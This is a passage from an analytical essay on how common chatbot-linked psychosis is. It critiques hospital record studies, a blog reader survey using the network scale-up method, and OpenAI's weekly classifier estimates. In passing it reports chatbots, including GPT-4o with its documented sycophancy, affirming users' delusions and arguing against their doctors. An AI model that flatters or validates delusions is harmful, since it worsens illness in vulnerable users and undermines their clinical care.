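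- 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, in the raters' judgment. The study calls this group "AI psychosis".
- 17 patients with neutral use, such as looking for recipes.
- 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

The first group is narrower than chatbot-linked psychosis as defined at the start, because the raters had to decide that the chatbot made the illness worse. They had no chat logs and relied on staff notes of what patients or relatives remembered. Some patients in the third group may have used chatbots without anyone recording it. If all of them had, and their use had worsened their psychosis, the count would double to 56.

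Of the 28 patients in the first group, 17 were in a first episode of psychosis. Using Torous's typology, the raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of these 28 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none. One case fitted no category.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients treated | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
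| Patients with relevant notes | 126, with any diagnosis | 73, all with psychotic disorders |
| Patients judged to have been harmed | 38, including 11 with worsened delusions | 28 with worsened psychosis |
| Share of all patients | 0.07% for any harm, 0.02% for delusions | 0.013% |

Few cases were catalysts, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients were in another category. A first episode can fall outside the catalyst category because a patient can have odd beliefs for months before seeing a psychiatrist, and a chatbot that strengthened those beliefs would count as an amplifier.

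Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. A first episode of psychosis can follow years of other mental illness, and unless these counts include treatment for the current episode, at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had already taken such medication and at least five had already been in hospital.

Even the three catalyst patients are not necessarily excess cases, since they might have become psychotic a few months later without a chatbot.

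### Changing the denominator

The 0.013% is the 28 patients divided by all 215,712 people in mental health care, most of whom presumably had conditions such as depression or anxiety. The paper's discussion describes the estimate as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", but that condition was not applied to the full group of 215,712. To calculate how often psychosis patients had this problem, the researchers would have to divide by the number of psychosis patients, which must be much smaller.

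The figure also isn't a rate among chatbot users. Surveys suggest that a large minority of psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health. In Diel's German clinic, 30.1% of the patients who answered the question had done so. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys of people with a past or present mental health condition, in which 38% of Dutch adults and 49% of Americans had used chatbots this way.

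The table applies the German figure to Vanderbilt, on the illustrative assumption that 5% of the hospital's mental health patients had a psychotic disorder.

| Denominator | Patients | The 28 cases as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in mental health care | 215,712 | 0.013% |
| Those who use chatbots for their mental health | 64,900 | 0.043% |
| Those with a psychotic disorder | 10,800 | 0.26% |
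| Those with a psychotic disorder who use chatbots in this way | 3,250 | 0.86% |

The last share is 66 times the first, although the number of cases is the same. The last two rows would be far more useful than the published figure to a psychiatrist who treats psychosis.

The 17 first-episode patients should be counted as a share of all first-episode patients Vanderbilt saw in the study period. That share would be about 5% if Vanderbilt saw 100 first episodes a year, and 1.3% if it saw 400. None of these percentages measures the risk that a chatbot will make someone psychotic.

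### Why the figure does not match OpenAI's

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with figures from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company used software that looks for signs of mental illness to estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The three percentages measure different things, although the hospital's figure is close to OpenAI's figure for messages.

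One difference is that the hospital counted patients over more than 40 months, or about 176 weeks, while OpenAI counted users in one week. If 0.07% of a fixed group of users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share affected over 176 weeks would be 0.07% if they are always the same people and about 12% if they are different people each week. The hospital's figure could therefore be anywhere from five to more than 900 times smaller than OpenAI's over the same period.

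Converting the hospital's figure into a weekly one makes the gap wider. If each of the 28 patients was ill for four months, about three of them would have been ill in an average week. Three out of 215,712 is 0.0014%, a fiftieth of OpenAI's share of weekly users. (This still divides by everyone treated over the whole period. The number of patients in care in any one week was certainly smaller.)

A share of messages is even less comparable with a share of patients. Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, and seven of them show signs of psychosis in about 14 messages each. Those seven are 0.07% of the users, and their roughly 100 messages showing signs of psychosis are 0.01% of the million sent. OpenAI's two percentages could therefore describe the same people. If everyone else sent twice as many messages, the share of messages would fall by almost half, even though just as many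 people were ill.

OpenAI's estimate also measures a different outcome, because it includes signs of psychosis or mania whether or not the chatbot made them worse. A man with schizophrenia who mentions his voices while asking for a recipe could count towards it, but the Vanderbilt raters would have put him in the neutral group. Vanderbilt also counted only people who had entered psychiatric care and received a diagnosis, whereas most ChatGPT users are not psychiatric patients.

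Percentages this small can easily match by chance. The 38 Danish patients make up 0.07% of those treated, the same percentage OpenAI reported for its weekly users, but some of the patients had eating disorders and no reported psychosis. The agreement between 0.013% and 0.01% is equally poor evidence that either estimate is right.

### Are first episodes really more common?

In the Vanderbilt study, 61% of the patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 18% of those whose use was neutral and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The 61% is based on only 28 patients, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 41% to 78%, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots.

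Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, gave Psychiatric News a plausible reason. People who are starting to become psychotic are "hungry for answers" about their confusing experiences, so they may ask a chatbot to explain what is happening. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years may recognise a suspicious thought as a symptom. Age alone doesn't explain the difference from the neutral group, since the two groups' median ages were 27.5 and 29.

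The same pattern could arise from how staff take notes. A doctor meeting a psychotic patient for the first time has to find out what has changed, and will usually ask about sleep, drugs, stress and daily life. If a patient has a long history of schizophrenia, a missed injection may seem enough to explain the episode. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 first-episode patients and 4,000 with an established illness, and chatbots worsen the psychosis of 1% of each group, or ten first-episode patients and 40 others. If staff record 60% of the first-episode cases but only 10% of the others, the notes will contain six first-episode cases and four others. First episodes will then make up 60% of the recorded cases, almost exactly the Vanderbilt result, even though the risk was the same in both groups.

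The neutral group has the opposite problem, because patients with long illnesses have many appointments, and each is another chance for someone to mention a harmless use of ChatGPT. Of the 17 patients in this group, 14 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The group's low share of first episodes may partly reflect how many notes staff had written about these patients.

Doctors may also explain similar cases differently. If two patients say that ChatGPT agrees with their delusions, a doctor may blame the chatbot if the patient is newly ill, but blame schizophrenia if the patient has had it for a long time. The raters would then tend to classify the two patients differently. Early psychosis may well be a time of special risk, but the Vanderbilt comparison will remain weak evidence of this until staff ask all patients the same questions.

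### Before and after GPT-4o

Staff documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that the high number coincides with that model's documented sycophancy, but that their study cannot establish causation.

After the release, the number of recorded cases per month rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. That later part made up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 of the 28 cases there. The actual number was 24. If cases were equally likely at any time, a count at least that high would occur only about once in 800 tries.

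Growth in chatbot use could explain much of this. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Use may have grown much faster among students. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares an early 2024 survey, in which 5% of 428 American students had sought such support, with its own later sample of first-year psychology students, in which 40% had. The two groups are too different to calculate a growth rate, but it is plausible that use increased several-fold over the study period.

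Staff also became more likely to notice problems linked to chatbots. Stories about delusional ChatGPT users spread in the summer of 2025, and the Vanderbilt clinicians were concerned enough to begin a study. If twice as many patients used chatbots after May 2024 and staff were about 2.3 times as likely to record a related problem, recorded cases would rise 4.5-fold even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models.

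The date of a note doesn't show which model the patient used. Staff named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and the later period includes months when many people used other versions, such as GPT-5, which Ms. A used before her second hospital stay. To test the effect of GPT-4o, researchers would need to know which model each patient used and how many patients used each one. The excess of later cases is compatible with a harmful model, but it would probably have appeared without one.

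### How many cases the notes miss

Both teams acknowledge that they found only recorded cases. Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so cases were usually recorded because the patient happened to mention one. Many patients may not mention them. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Adults in psychiatric care may be more open, but a patient who sees the chatbot as a secret ally against the doctors has a reason not to mention it.

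Results from the German clinic suggest how much chatbot use the notes can miss. Diel and colleagues asked new patients about chatbots in a questionnaire between October 2025 and March 2026. Of 1,048 patients, 245 (23%) said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. That percentage counts the 236 who left the question blank as not having done so. In the Danish records, only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients (0.23%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot for any reason.

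This hundredfold gap somewhat overstates how much chatbot use the Danish notes missed. The German clinic asked its patients later, when more people used chatbots, and it mainly treats depression, anxiety, trauma and similar conditions. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had ever used a chatbot, that would be 2,700 people, and the notes would have recorded chatbot use for fewer than one in 20 of them.

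Staff probably record a larger share of harmful chatbot use than of ordinary use. If the notes contain a share *s* of all harmful cases, the true number is the recorded number divided by *s*.

| | As recorded | If staff recorded one case in five | If staff recorded one case in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, worsened psychosis | 28 (0.013%) | 140 (0.065%) | 560 (0.26%) |
| Denmark, worsened delusions | 11 (0.02%) | 55 (0.10%) | 220 (0.41%) |
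| Denmark, any possible harm | 38 (0.07%) | 190 (0.35%) | 760 (1.4%) |

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. The table also assumes that the chatbot worsened the illness in every recorded case. If it did so in only half of the Vanderbilt cases, the last column would contain 280 patients instead of 560.

A larger count would not show how many excess cases there were. If chatbots played the same mix of roles for 560 Vanderbilt patients as for the recorded 28, a chatbot would have been a catalyst for 60 of them, or about 18 a year. Some or all of those 60 might have fallen ill anyway. The correction also leaves out everyone who never reached the hospital.

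How often clinicians record chatbot use can vary greatly within one hospital. The Nashville psychologist who told the New York Times about seven patients in one year works at Vanderbilt, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. If those seven are among the study's 28, a single clinician saw a quarter of the cases. The psychologist may have seen more of these patients because of a special interest in psychosis, or other staff may have seen similar patients without asking about chatbots. The seven cannot simply be added to the 28, because the two counts may overlap. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* describes a psychiatrist who has started to ask his psychosis patients about chatbots, though he had not yet treated anyone whose illness a chatbot had triggered. A search of his hospital's records would find more chatbot users among his patients than among those of a colleague who doesn't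 ask.

### What routine questions would add

If staff asked every patient about chatbots, a hospital could count both the users who got worse and those who stayed well. It could also compare first-episode patients fairly with others, because both groups would have answered the same questions. The German clinic shows that this is practical. Among patients there who had used chatbots for their mental health and answered a further question, 61% had turned to one in a personal crisis, and two-thirds of them found it unhelpful. Few of these experiences would have appeared in doctors' notes if staff hadn't asked.

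A study of psychosis would need to ask patients more than whether they use chatbots. Shah and Morrin, who described the man whose chatbot argued against his doctors, suggest asking which models a patient uses, why and how often, and how this affects work and relationships. The content of the conversations matters too. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out that a chatbot may have given patients new interpretations of themselves that their clinician doesn't know about. Staff would also need to ask when heavy use began and when the first symptoms appeared, to check for reverse causation.

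A hospital could use such answers to look for a link between heavy chatbot use and first episodes of psychosis. Suppose 20% of first-episode patients had talked to a chatbot for hours a day before their first symptoms, compared with 10% of people of the same age and sex without psychosis. The odds of heavy use would be 0.25 in the first group and 0.11 in the second, a ratio of 2.25. This would suggest that heavy users were at higher risk, though insomnia or loneliness might explain both the chatting and the illness. The comparison group should ideally come from outside psychiatric care, because other psychiatric patients may also use chatbots more than healthy people do, which would hide part of a real effect.

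Finding out whether chatbot use is associated with relapse would be much easier. If 30% of patients with an established psychotic illness returned to hospital within a year, compared with 40% of heavy chatbot users with such an illness, a study could reliably detect the difference with about 350 patients in each group. A trial of first episodes would need nearly 90,000 per group. Several hospitals together could recruit enough patients for the relapse study, but they would still have to allow for differences between the groups, such as worse sleep among the heavy users.

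Hamilton Morrin plans a similar record search in London, described in South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*. The project will use anonymised records to find out how often notes mention chatbots, which patients use them and for what. The researchers will also review a set of records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use contributed to their symptoms. As of December 2026, no results appear to be public. The project will have the same under-recording problem as the Danish and Tennessee studies because it relies on notes that staff wrote for other purposes.

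## A readers' survey that estimated yearly incidence

Hospital notes miss people who never see a clinician, but friends, relatives and colleagues may notice some of them. In August 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers about the people around them and used their answers to estimate yearly incidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he estimated that about 1 in 10,000 people a year develop chatbot-linked psychosis on a loose definition, and 1 in 100,000 on a strict one. He meant these as order-of-magnitude estimates, made in "the total absence of any other attempt to study this condition".

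### From 77 cases to 1 in 10,000

Alexander asked for volunteers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395* without naming the topic, because people who had seen a case would have had more reason to take part if they knew what the survey was about. He told readers to commit to the survey before opening it and to keep its subject secret. He admitted that selection bias was still possible.

He received 4,156 responses. The main question was whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close to you" covered the respondent, family, co-workers and 100 closest friends. About 71 people (1.7%) said yes, and a few of them knew of more than one case, bringing the total to 77 cases.

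To get a denominator, Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers on top of the 100 friends:

4,156 respondents × 150 contacts = 623,400 people

77 / 623,400 = about 1 in 8,000

He reasoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so this was roughly a yearly incidence, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000. But ChatGPT had been available for almost three years. If the cases built up evenly over two years, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 16,000.

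The 623,400 people include those who never use a chatbot. If only half of them used one, the loose rate among users would be about 1 in 4,000. Multiplying Alexander's rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users therefore applies a rate for users and non-users combined to users alone.

### A method for counting hidden groups

Alexander's calculation resembles the network scale-up method, which researchers use to count people whom ordinary surveys miss. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) traces the method to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985. To estimate how many people had died, a researcher asked people around the city how many victims they knew.

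The method assumes that people's acquaintances are, on average, a fair sample of the population:

m / c = e / t

Here m is the number of people a respondent knows in the hidden group, c is the total number the respondent knows, e is the size of the hidden group and t is the size of the population. Suppose 1,000 people each know 300 others and together report 30 earthquake deaths. That is 30 deaths among 300,000 acquaintances, or 1 in 10,000, so the estimate for a city of ten million would be about 1,000 deaths.

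Researchers have since used this method to estimate the number of sex workers and drug users, and *Using Social Networks to Estimate the Number of COVID-19 Cases* lists suicide attempts among its other uses. The method suits rare conditions because each respondent reports on many people. If Alexander had asked his 4,156 readers only about themselves, he could have expected about half a case at a rate of 1 in 8,000.

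The hardest part is finding c, since few people can say how many others they know. Researchers often ask people how many of their acquaintances belong to groups of known size, such as people with a certain first name, and estimate c from the answers. *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator* calls this the known population method. Others, like Alexander, use a fixed figure. *Population size estimation of female sex workers using network scale-up method*, a study in the Iranian city of Kermanshah, assumed that each man knew 90 women of reproductive age and each woman 120.

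Estimates of c, the number of people an average person knows, vary widely. *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men* describes an online survey that estimated 364 acquaintances per person in Japan, where earlier studies had found about 200. Alexander's figure of 150 is lower, but he limited his question to family, co-workers and the 100 closest friends, a much smaller group than everyone a person knows. This makes it a weak objection that his figure was far below a published one of 750, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

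### Twins and people named Michael

Alexander checked his method by asking respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. If each respondent had 150 such contacts, the answers implied that 0.3% of people had an identical twin, against a known rate of 0.4%, and that 1.2% were named Michael, against 1.3% in the United States.

These answers can also be used to correct the assumed figure of 150 contacts. The answers about Michaels give 150 × 1.2 / 1.3, or about 138, and those about twins give about 113. Pooling the two gives 132, which would change the loose estimate only slightly, to 1 in 7,100.

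The questions were imperfect. One respondent, writing in code on Astral Codex Ten to keep the survey secret, complained that "M", evidently Michael, was too English a name for many foreigners. The same person apparently knew many twins but not which were identical, which would explain a shortage of identical twins in the answers. Another reader replied that almost 75% of the blog's survey-takers came from English-speaking countries.

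Even perfect results would have shown only that respondents can count their contacts. People know the names of nearly all their contacts, and names don't change, but they may not know about a friend's psychotic episode if it began after they last saw the friend or if the friend is hiding it. Laga and colleagues call this transmission error, and cite a study in which people with HIV said that only 49% of their relatives knew about the infection. If respondents recognised only half of the breakdowns among their contacts, the true rate would be twice the survey's estimate, or about 1 in 4,000.

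Several readers thought Alexander's survey had missed more than half of the cases. One said they would probably have noticed psychosis in fewer than 30 of the people they knew. Another first suggested that the survey had found between a sixth and a third of the cases, then settled on between a quarter and a half.

Respondents may instead have overcounted cases. Laga and colleagues report that people tend to overcount their acquaintances in small groups and undercount those in large ones. Accurate answers about Michaels and identical twins cannot rule out this error, because Michaels are about 100 times as common as the reported cases of AI psychosis, and identical twins about 30 times. Gossip could also lead to overcounting. A dramatic breakdown becomes known well beyond the person's close friends, and a respondent who has heard the story may count someone who isn't among their 150 closest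 contacts.

One reader proposed a better check, which was to ask about psychosis unrelated to chatbots. At the average incidence of 26.6 per 100,000, about 166 of the 623,400 contacts should have had a first episode within a year. If respondents had reported 83, Alexander could have concluded that they notice about half of all new cases and doubled his estimate.

### How far off the estimate could be

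With 77 cases, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61 to 96 cases, or from 1 in 10,300 to 1 in 6,500. The assumptions behind the estimate affect it more than chance does.

| Assumption changed | Loose estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,100 |
| 132 contacts each, from the twins and Michaels | 1 in 7,100 |
| 75 contacts each | 1 in 4,000 |
| Respondents see half of the cases | 1 in 4,000 |
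| Respondents would notice psychosis in only 30 people | 1 in 1,600 |
| Cases built up over two years | 1 in 16,200 |

The corrections for fewer contacts and for unseen cases can overlap. A reader who says "I don't really have 150 close contacts" and one who says "I wouldn't know if half of them were psychotic" may be describing the same problem. In that case, applying both corrections would quadruple the estimated rate when it should only double.

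The survey probably missed some cases because of isolation. If people who become delusional with a chatbot have half as many friends as others do, half as many respondents will know them, and the survey will find only half the cases. Checking the method on twins and Michaels could not reveal this error, because neither group has any particular reason to be lonely.

In *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014), Feehan and Salganik deal with both isolation and secrecy by adding a second survey, which asks members of the hidden group how many people know they belong to it. Researchers could ask recovered chatbot users how many friends, relatives and colleagues had known about the episode. If the average were 50 people instead of the 150 Alexander assumed, the loose rate would triple, to about 1 in 2,700.

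Alexander's respondents were also volunteers from a single blog, whereas the scale-up studies of homelessness described in *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness?* start from a random sample, drawn for example from a list of telephone numbers or addresses. Alexander thought his readers' enthusiasm for AI might raise the rate and their education and knowledge of AI might lower it, and he called the overall effect "a wash". He found no difference between Americans and others, but this doesn't show that either group resembles the public. His better argument is that the survey mainly concerns the readers' friends and families, who are probably more typical than the readers.

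Some respondents may have invented cases. One reader cited "Lizardman's constant", the blog's name for the roughly 4% of people who will say yes to almost anything in a survey, and noted that only 1.7% had said yes to this question. Another recommended looking at the written descriptions, which did not all seem made up. Alexander found 66 descriptions clear enough to classify and judged that six didn't involve psychosis, for example because the person only treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. Counting only the remaining 60 gives 1 in 10,400, so false answers would not change the loose estimate much unless many of these descriptions were invented too.

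Two respondents who knew each other discovered afterwards that they had reported the same person. Such double counting makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it up or down, because readers with friends in common also count their healthy friends twice. Gossip, however, can push the estimate up, because it spreads news of people who become ill but not of those who stay healthy.

### The 60 cases and the strict estimate

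Alexander sorted the 60 people into groups based on what respondents had written about them. Dividing the number of people in each group by the same 623,400 contacts gives a rate for each.

| Description | People | Share of the 60 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | 19 | 32% | 1 in 33,000 |
| Not previously psychotic, but had a major risk factor | 19 | 32% | 1 in 33,000 |
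| No known risk factor, and became eccentric but not clearly psychotic | 16 | 27% | 1 in 39,000 |
| No known risk factor, and became clearly psychotic | 6 | 10% | 1 in 104,000 |

The risk factors included drugs that can cause psychosis, an obsession with conspiracy theories, and diagnoses such as post-traumatic stress disorder. The eccentric group included people who had taken up crackpot mathematics or crystals, or thought the AI had "awoken", but otherwise lived much as before.

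For the strict estimate, Alexander kept only the six people in the last row. They were a tenth of the 60, so he took a tenth of his loose rate and got 1 in 100,000 a year. Chance affects this estimate far more than the one based on 77 cases. The 95% interval for a count of six is about two to 13, which puts the yearly rate between 1 in 283,000 and 1 in 48,000. Invented answers also matter more, since four cases would be added to the six if one respondent in 1,000 made up a story about a healthy friend who became psychotic.

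Alexander could place people in this group only because nobody had mentioned an earlier problem. A co-worker may not know about a previous breakdown, a parent with schizophrenia or a cannabis habit, so some of the six may belong in the first two rows. The strict definition also leaves out everyone with a known risk factor, including people who might have stayed well without the chatbot. The strict rate could therefore overstate or understate how many people chatbots made ill.

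### Cases that would have happened anyway

Both estimates count people who fell ill while using a chatbot, whatever the cause. One reader asked how many newly psychotic people the survey should have found by chance. If just one in 28 of the 166 people expected to have a first episode had been using a chatbot heavily enough for a friend to connect it with the illness, respondents would have known of six such cases even if chatbots were harmless. The survey cannot show whether the six cases it found would have occurred anyway.

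The loose estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 a year is even less suitable as a measure of excess first episodes, because 35 of the 60 people had either been psychotic before or never clearly became so. That leaves 25 possible first episodes, or about 4 per 100,000 a year, and some of the 19 people with risk factors may not have become fully psychotic either. Even if a chatbot had caused all 25, the ordinary incidence of psychosis would rise by only about 15%. Ten extra cases per 100,000 would raise it by more than a third, and one reader suggested that chatbots might be increasing psychosis by half. Detecting a 15% rise reliably would take about 1.3 million person-years, even with a perfect register of first episodes. These figures leave out any harm to the 19 people who were already ill.

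Another reader urged Alexander to add the question to his annual survey, because the trend might be more informative than the rate in a single year. This is a good idea, since many of the errors would cancel out. If respondents noticed half of the cases in both years, both estimates would be half the true rate, but the percentage change between them would be correct. With about 4,000 respondents each time, the comparison could reliably detect a rise of about 50% or more. Publicity could still create a false increase, as it can in counts of news stories.

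## OpenAI's weekly figures

Alexander's respondents could report only the breakdowns they had noticed, but OpenAI can search users' conversations, including those of people who never tell a friend or see a doctor. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious distress.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
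|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the percentages together would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

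Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gave 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with suicidal intent. (At ordinary rates, about 1,800 of 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week.)

### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged real conversations that seemed to fit them.

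The guide for psychosis and mania also covers milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. The 0.07% refers to possible "mental health emergencies", and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a user with only an isolated delusion would count. Many of the people in the press cases had delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought, so including or excluding such users could change the figure a lot. OpenAI also doesn't state how many conversations the system examined, or how many suspicious messages a user had to send to count as a case.

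OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable. This doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.07%, because the clinicians weren't judging which users were ill. Even for replies, the agreement is modest. At 74%, the middle of the range, kappa is 0.48 if the clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, and only 0.19 if they called a fifth of them undesirable. The post gives no figure for how often clinicians agree that a user shows signs of psychosis, which would be more relevant here.

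### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI's detection system is a classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories. Three percentages describe how well a classifier works:

- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom it flags. OpenAI calls this recall.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are ill. OpenAI calls this precision.

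Suppose one user in 10,000 is ill, and a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. These would be superb results for software that reads chat messages. Among a million users, it would produce the following:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 flagged users, or 9%, are ill. The classifier wrongly flags just one healthy person in 1,000, but there are so many healthy people that false alarms outnumber real cases ten to one. If the same classifier were used on a group in which one person in 100 was ill, 91% of the people it flagged would be ill.

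OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, which also uses the example of a condition that affects one person in 10,000. It describes a trade-off between precision and recall, in which a system that flags only the most obvious cases raises few false alarms but misses many people. The company accepted some false alarms to miss fewer people, but it does not report its system's precision or recall.

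### Correcting the 0.07%

Anyone who knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity could work out the true share of ill users. The flagged share is made up of ill people whom the classifier caught and healthy people whom it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

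If the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, the true share is (0.0007 − 0.0005) / 0.7995, or about 0.025%, which is 200,000 of 800 million users. The classifier would flag 160,000 of them, along with 400,000 healthy people. The table shows estimates under other assumptions.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of users | Ill users among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.088% | 700,000 |
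| 80% | 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 80% | 99.93% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.12% | 960,000 |
| 20% | 99.99% | 0.30% | 2,400,000 |

Two extra false alarms per 10,000 healthy users would reduce the estimate from 200,000 people to zero. Some people with psychosis certainly use ChatGPT, so the true number is above zero, but the published percentage is compatible with both a few thousand ill users and more than two million. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its results significantly.

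False alarms also accumulate over a week of messages. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and OpenAI counts a user after a single flagged message. The classifier would then flag about 0.07% of healthy people who send 70 messages a week, the same share that OpenAI reported, and about 0.7% of those who send 700. Heavy users would seem ten times as likely to be psychotic even if they were equally healthy. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence than a single message, but outsiders can't correct for this error without knowing how it decides which users to count.

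### Who could check the classifier

OpenAI could estimate precision with a fairly small study in which clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and judge how many seem ill. If the system had 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, they should find about 286, with a margin of error of about 28. Some cases would remain doubtful, because a person describing a delusion may be writing a novel or asking about a relative.

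Measuring sensitivity requires far more reading, because the missed cases are spread among the unflagged users. Under the same assumptions, the classifier would miss 40,000 ill people among 799 million unflagged users, or one in 20,000. To find 50 of them, clinicians would have to read a week of conversations from about a million people.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that searches millions of messages for alarming conversations and cannot keep up. If a reviewer needed five minutes per user, checking all 560,000 people flagged for psychosis or mania in one week would take about 47,000 hours, a week's work for nearly 1,200 full-time staff. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would take 83 hours. A shortage of reviewers could explain why help arrives late, but it would not prevent OpenAI from measuring what share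 of users are flagged correctly.

The reviewers' main job is to intervene in dangerous cases. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it tells the police about imminent and credible threats to other people, and that experts help assess difficult cases. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. A trained reviewer checks each alert before it goes out, ideally within an hour, though OpenAI says an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. The number of alerts or police referrals would be a poor measure of illness, because it depends on how many cases the team has time to review and how serious a case must be before anyone acts.

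An outside test in October 2026 suggests that OpenAI's alert system can miss obvious cases. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI replied that linked accounts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts.

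Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of the October 2025 classifier from this test, because an alert can fail to arrive if the software misses the danger, a reviewer rejects the alert, or the accounts aren't properly linked. But if OpenAI's weekly estimates also relied on signs that build up over several weeks, they would miss people who had only recently fallen ill.

Better checking would require more people to read private conversations. People already read some of them for commercial reasons. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that the messages can contain sensitive personal information.

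### Signs of illness with any cause

Even a perfect classifier would count people with signs of psychosis or mania whatever the cause, and both conditions are common enough that the 0.07% is unsurprising. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia and about one in 200 has bipolar disorder. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, about 6.7 million of them would have one of these illnesses, roughly 12 times the 560,000 flagged. Most people with these illnesses are not acutely unwell in any given week, and many who are will not reveal it to a chatbot. The 0.07% could therefore consist entirely of false alarms and people who would have been ill anyway.

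The 0.07% could equally include many people whom chatbots had made ill. Of 800 million users, about 213,000 would have a first episode of psychosis each year even without chatbots. If each of them showed signs of it in their ChatGPT conversations for four months, they would make up 0.009% of users in an average week. If chatbots doubled the number of first episodes, another 213,000 people would become psychotic every year, but the weekly figure would rise only from 0.07% to 0.079%. One additional false alarm per 10,000 users would raise it by about the same amount.

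The suicide figure is also unsurprising. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, 0.24% would have them in an average week. OpenAI's 0.15% is lower, but it covers users of all ages around the world and counts only those who explicitly mentioned planning or intent.

Outsiders also can't convert the weekly share into a yearly one because, as in the comparison with Vanderbilt, they don't know how often the same people return. The formula is

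yearly share = weekly share × 52 / average number of weeks in which each person shows signs

With an average of ten weeks, the yearly share would be 0.36%.

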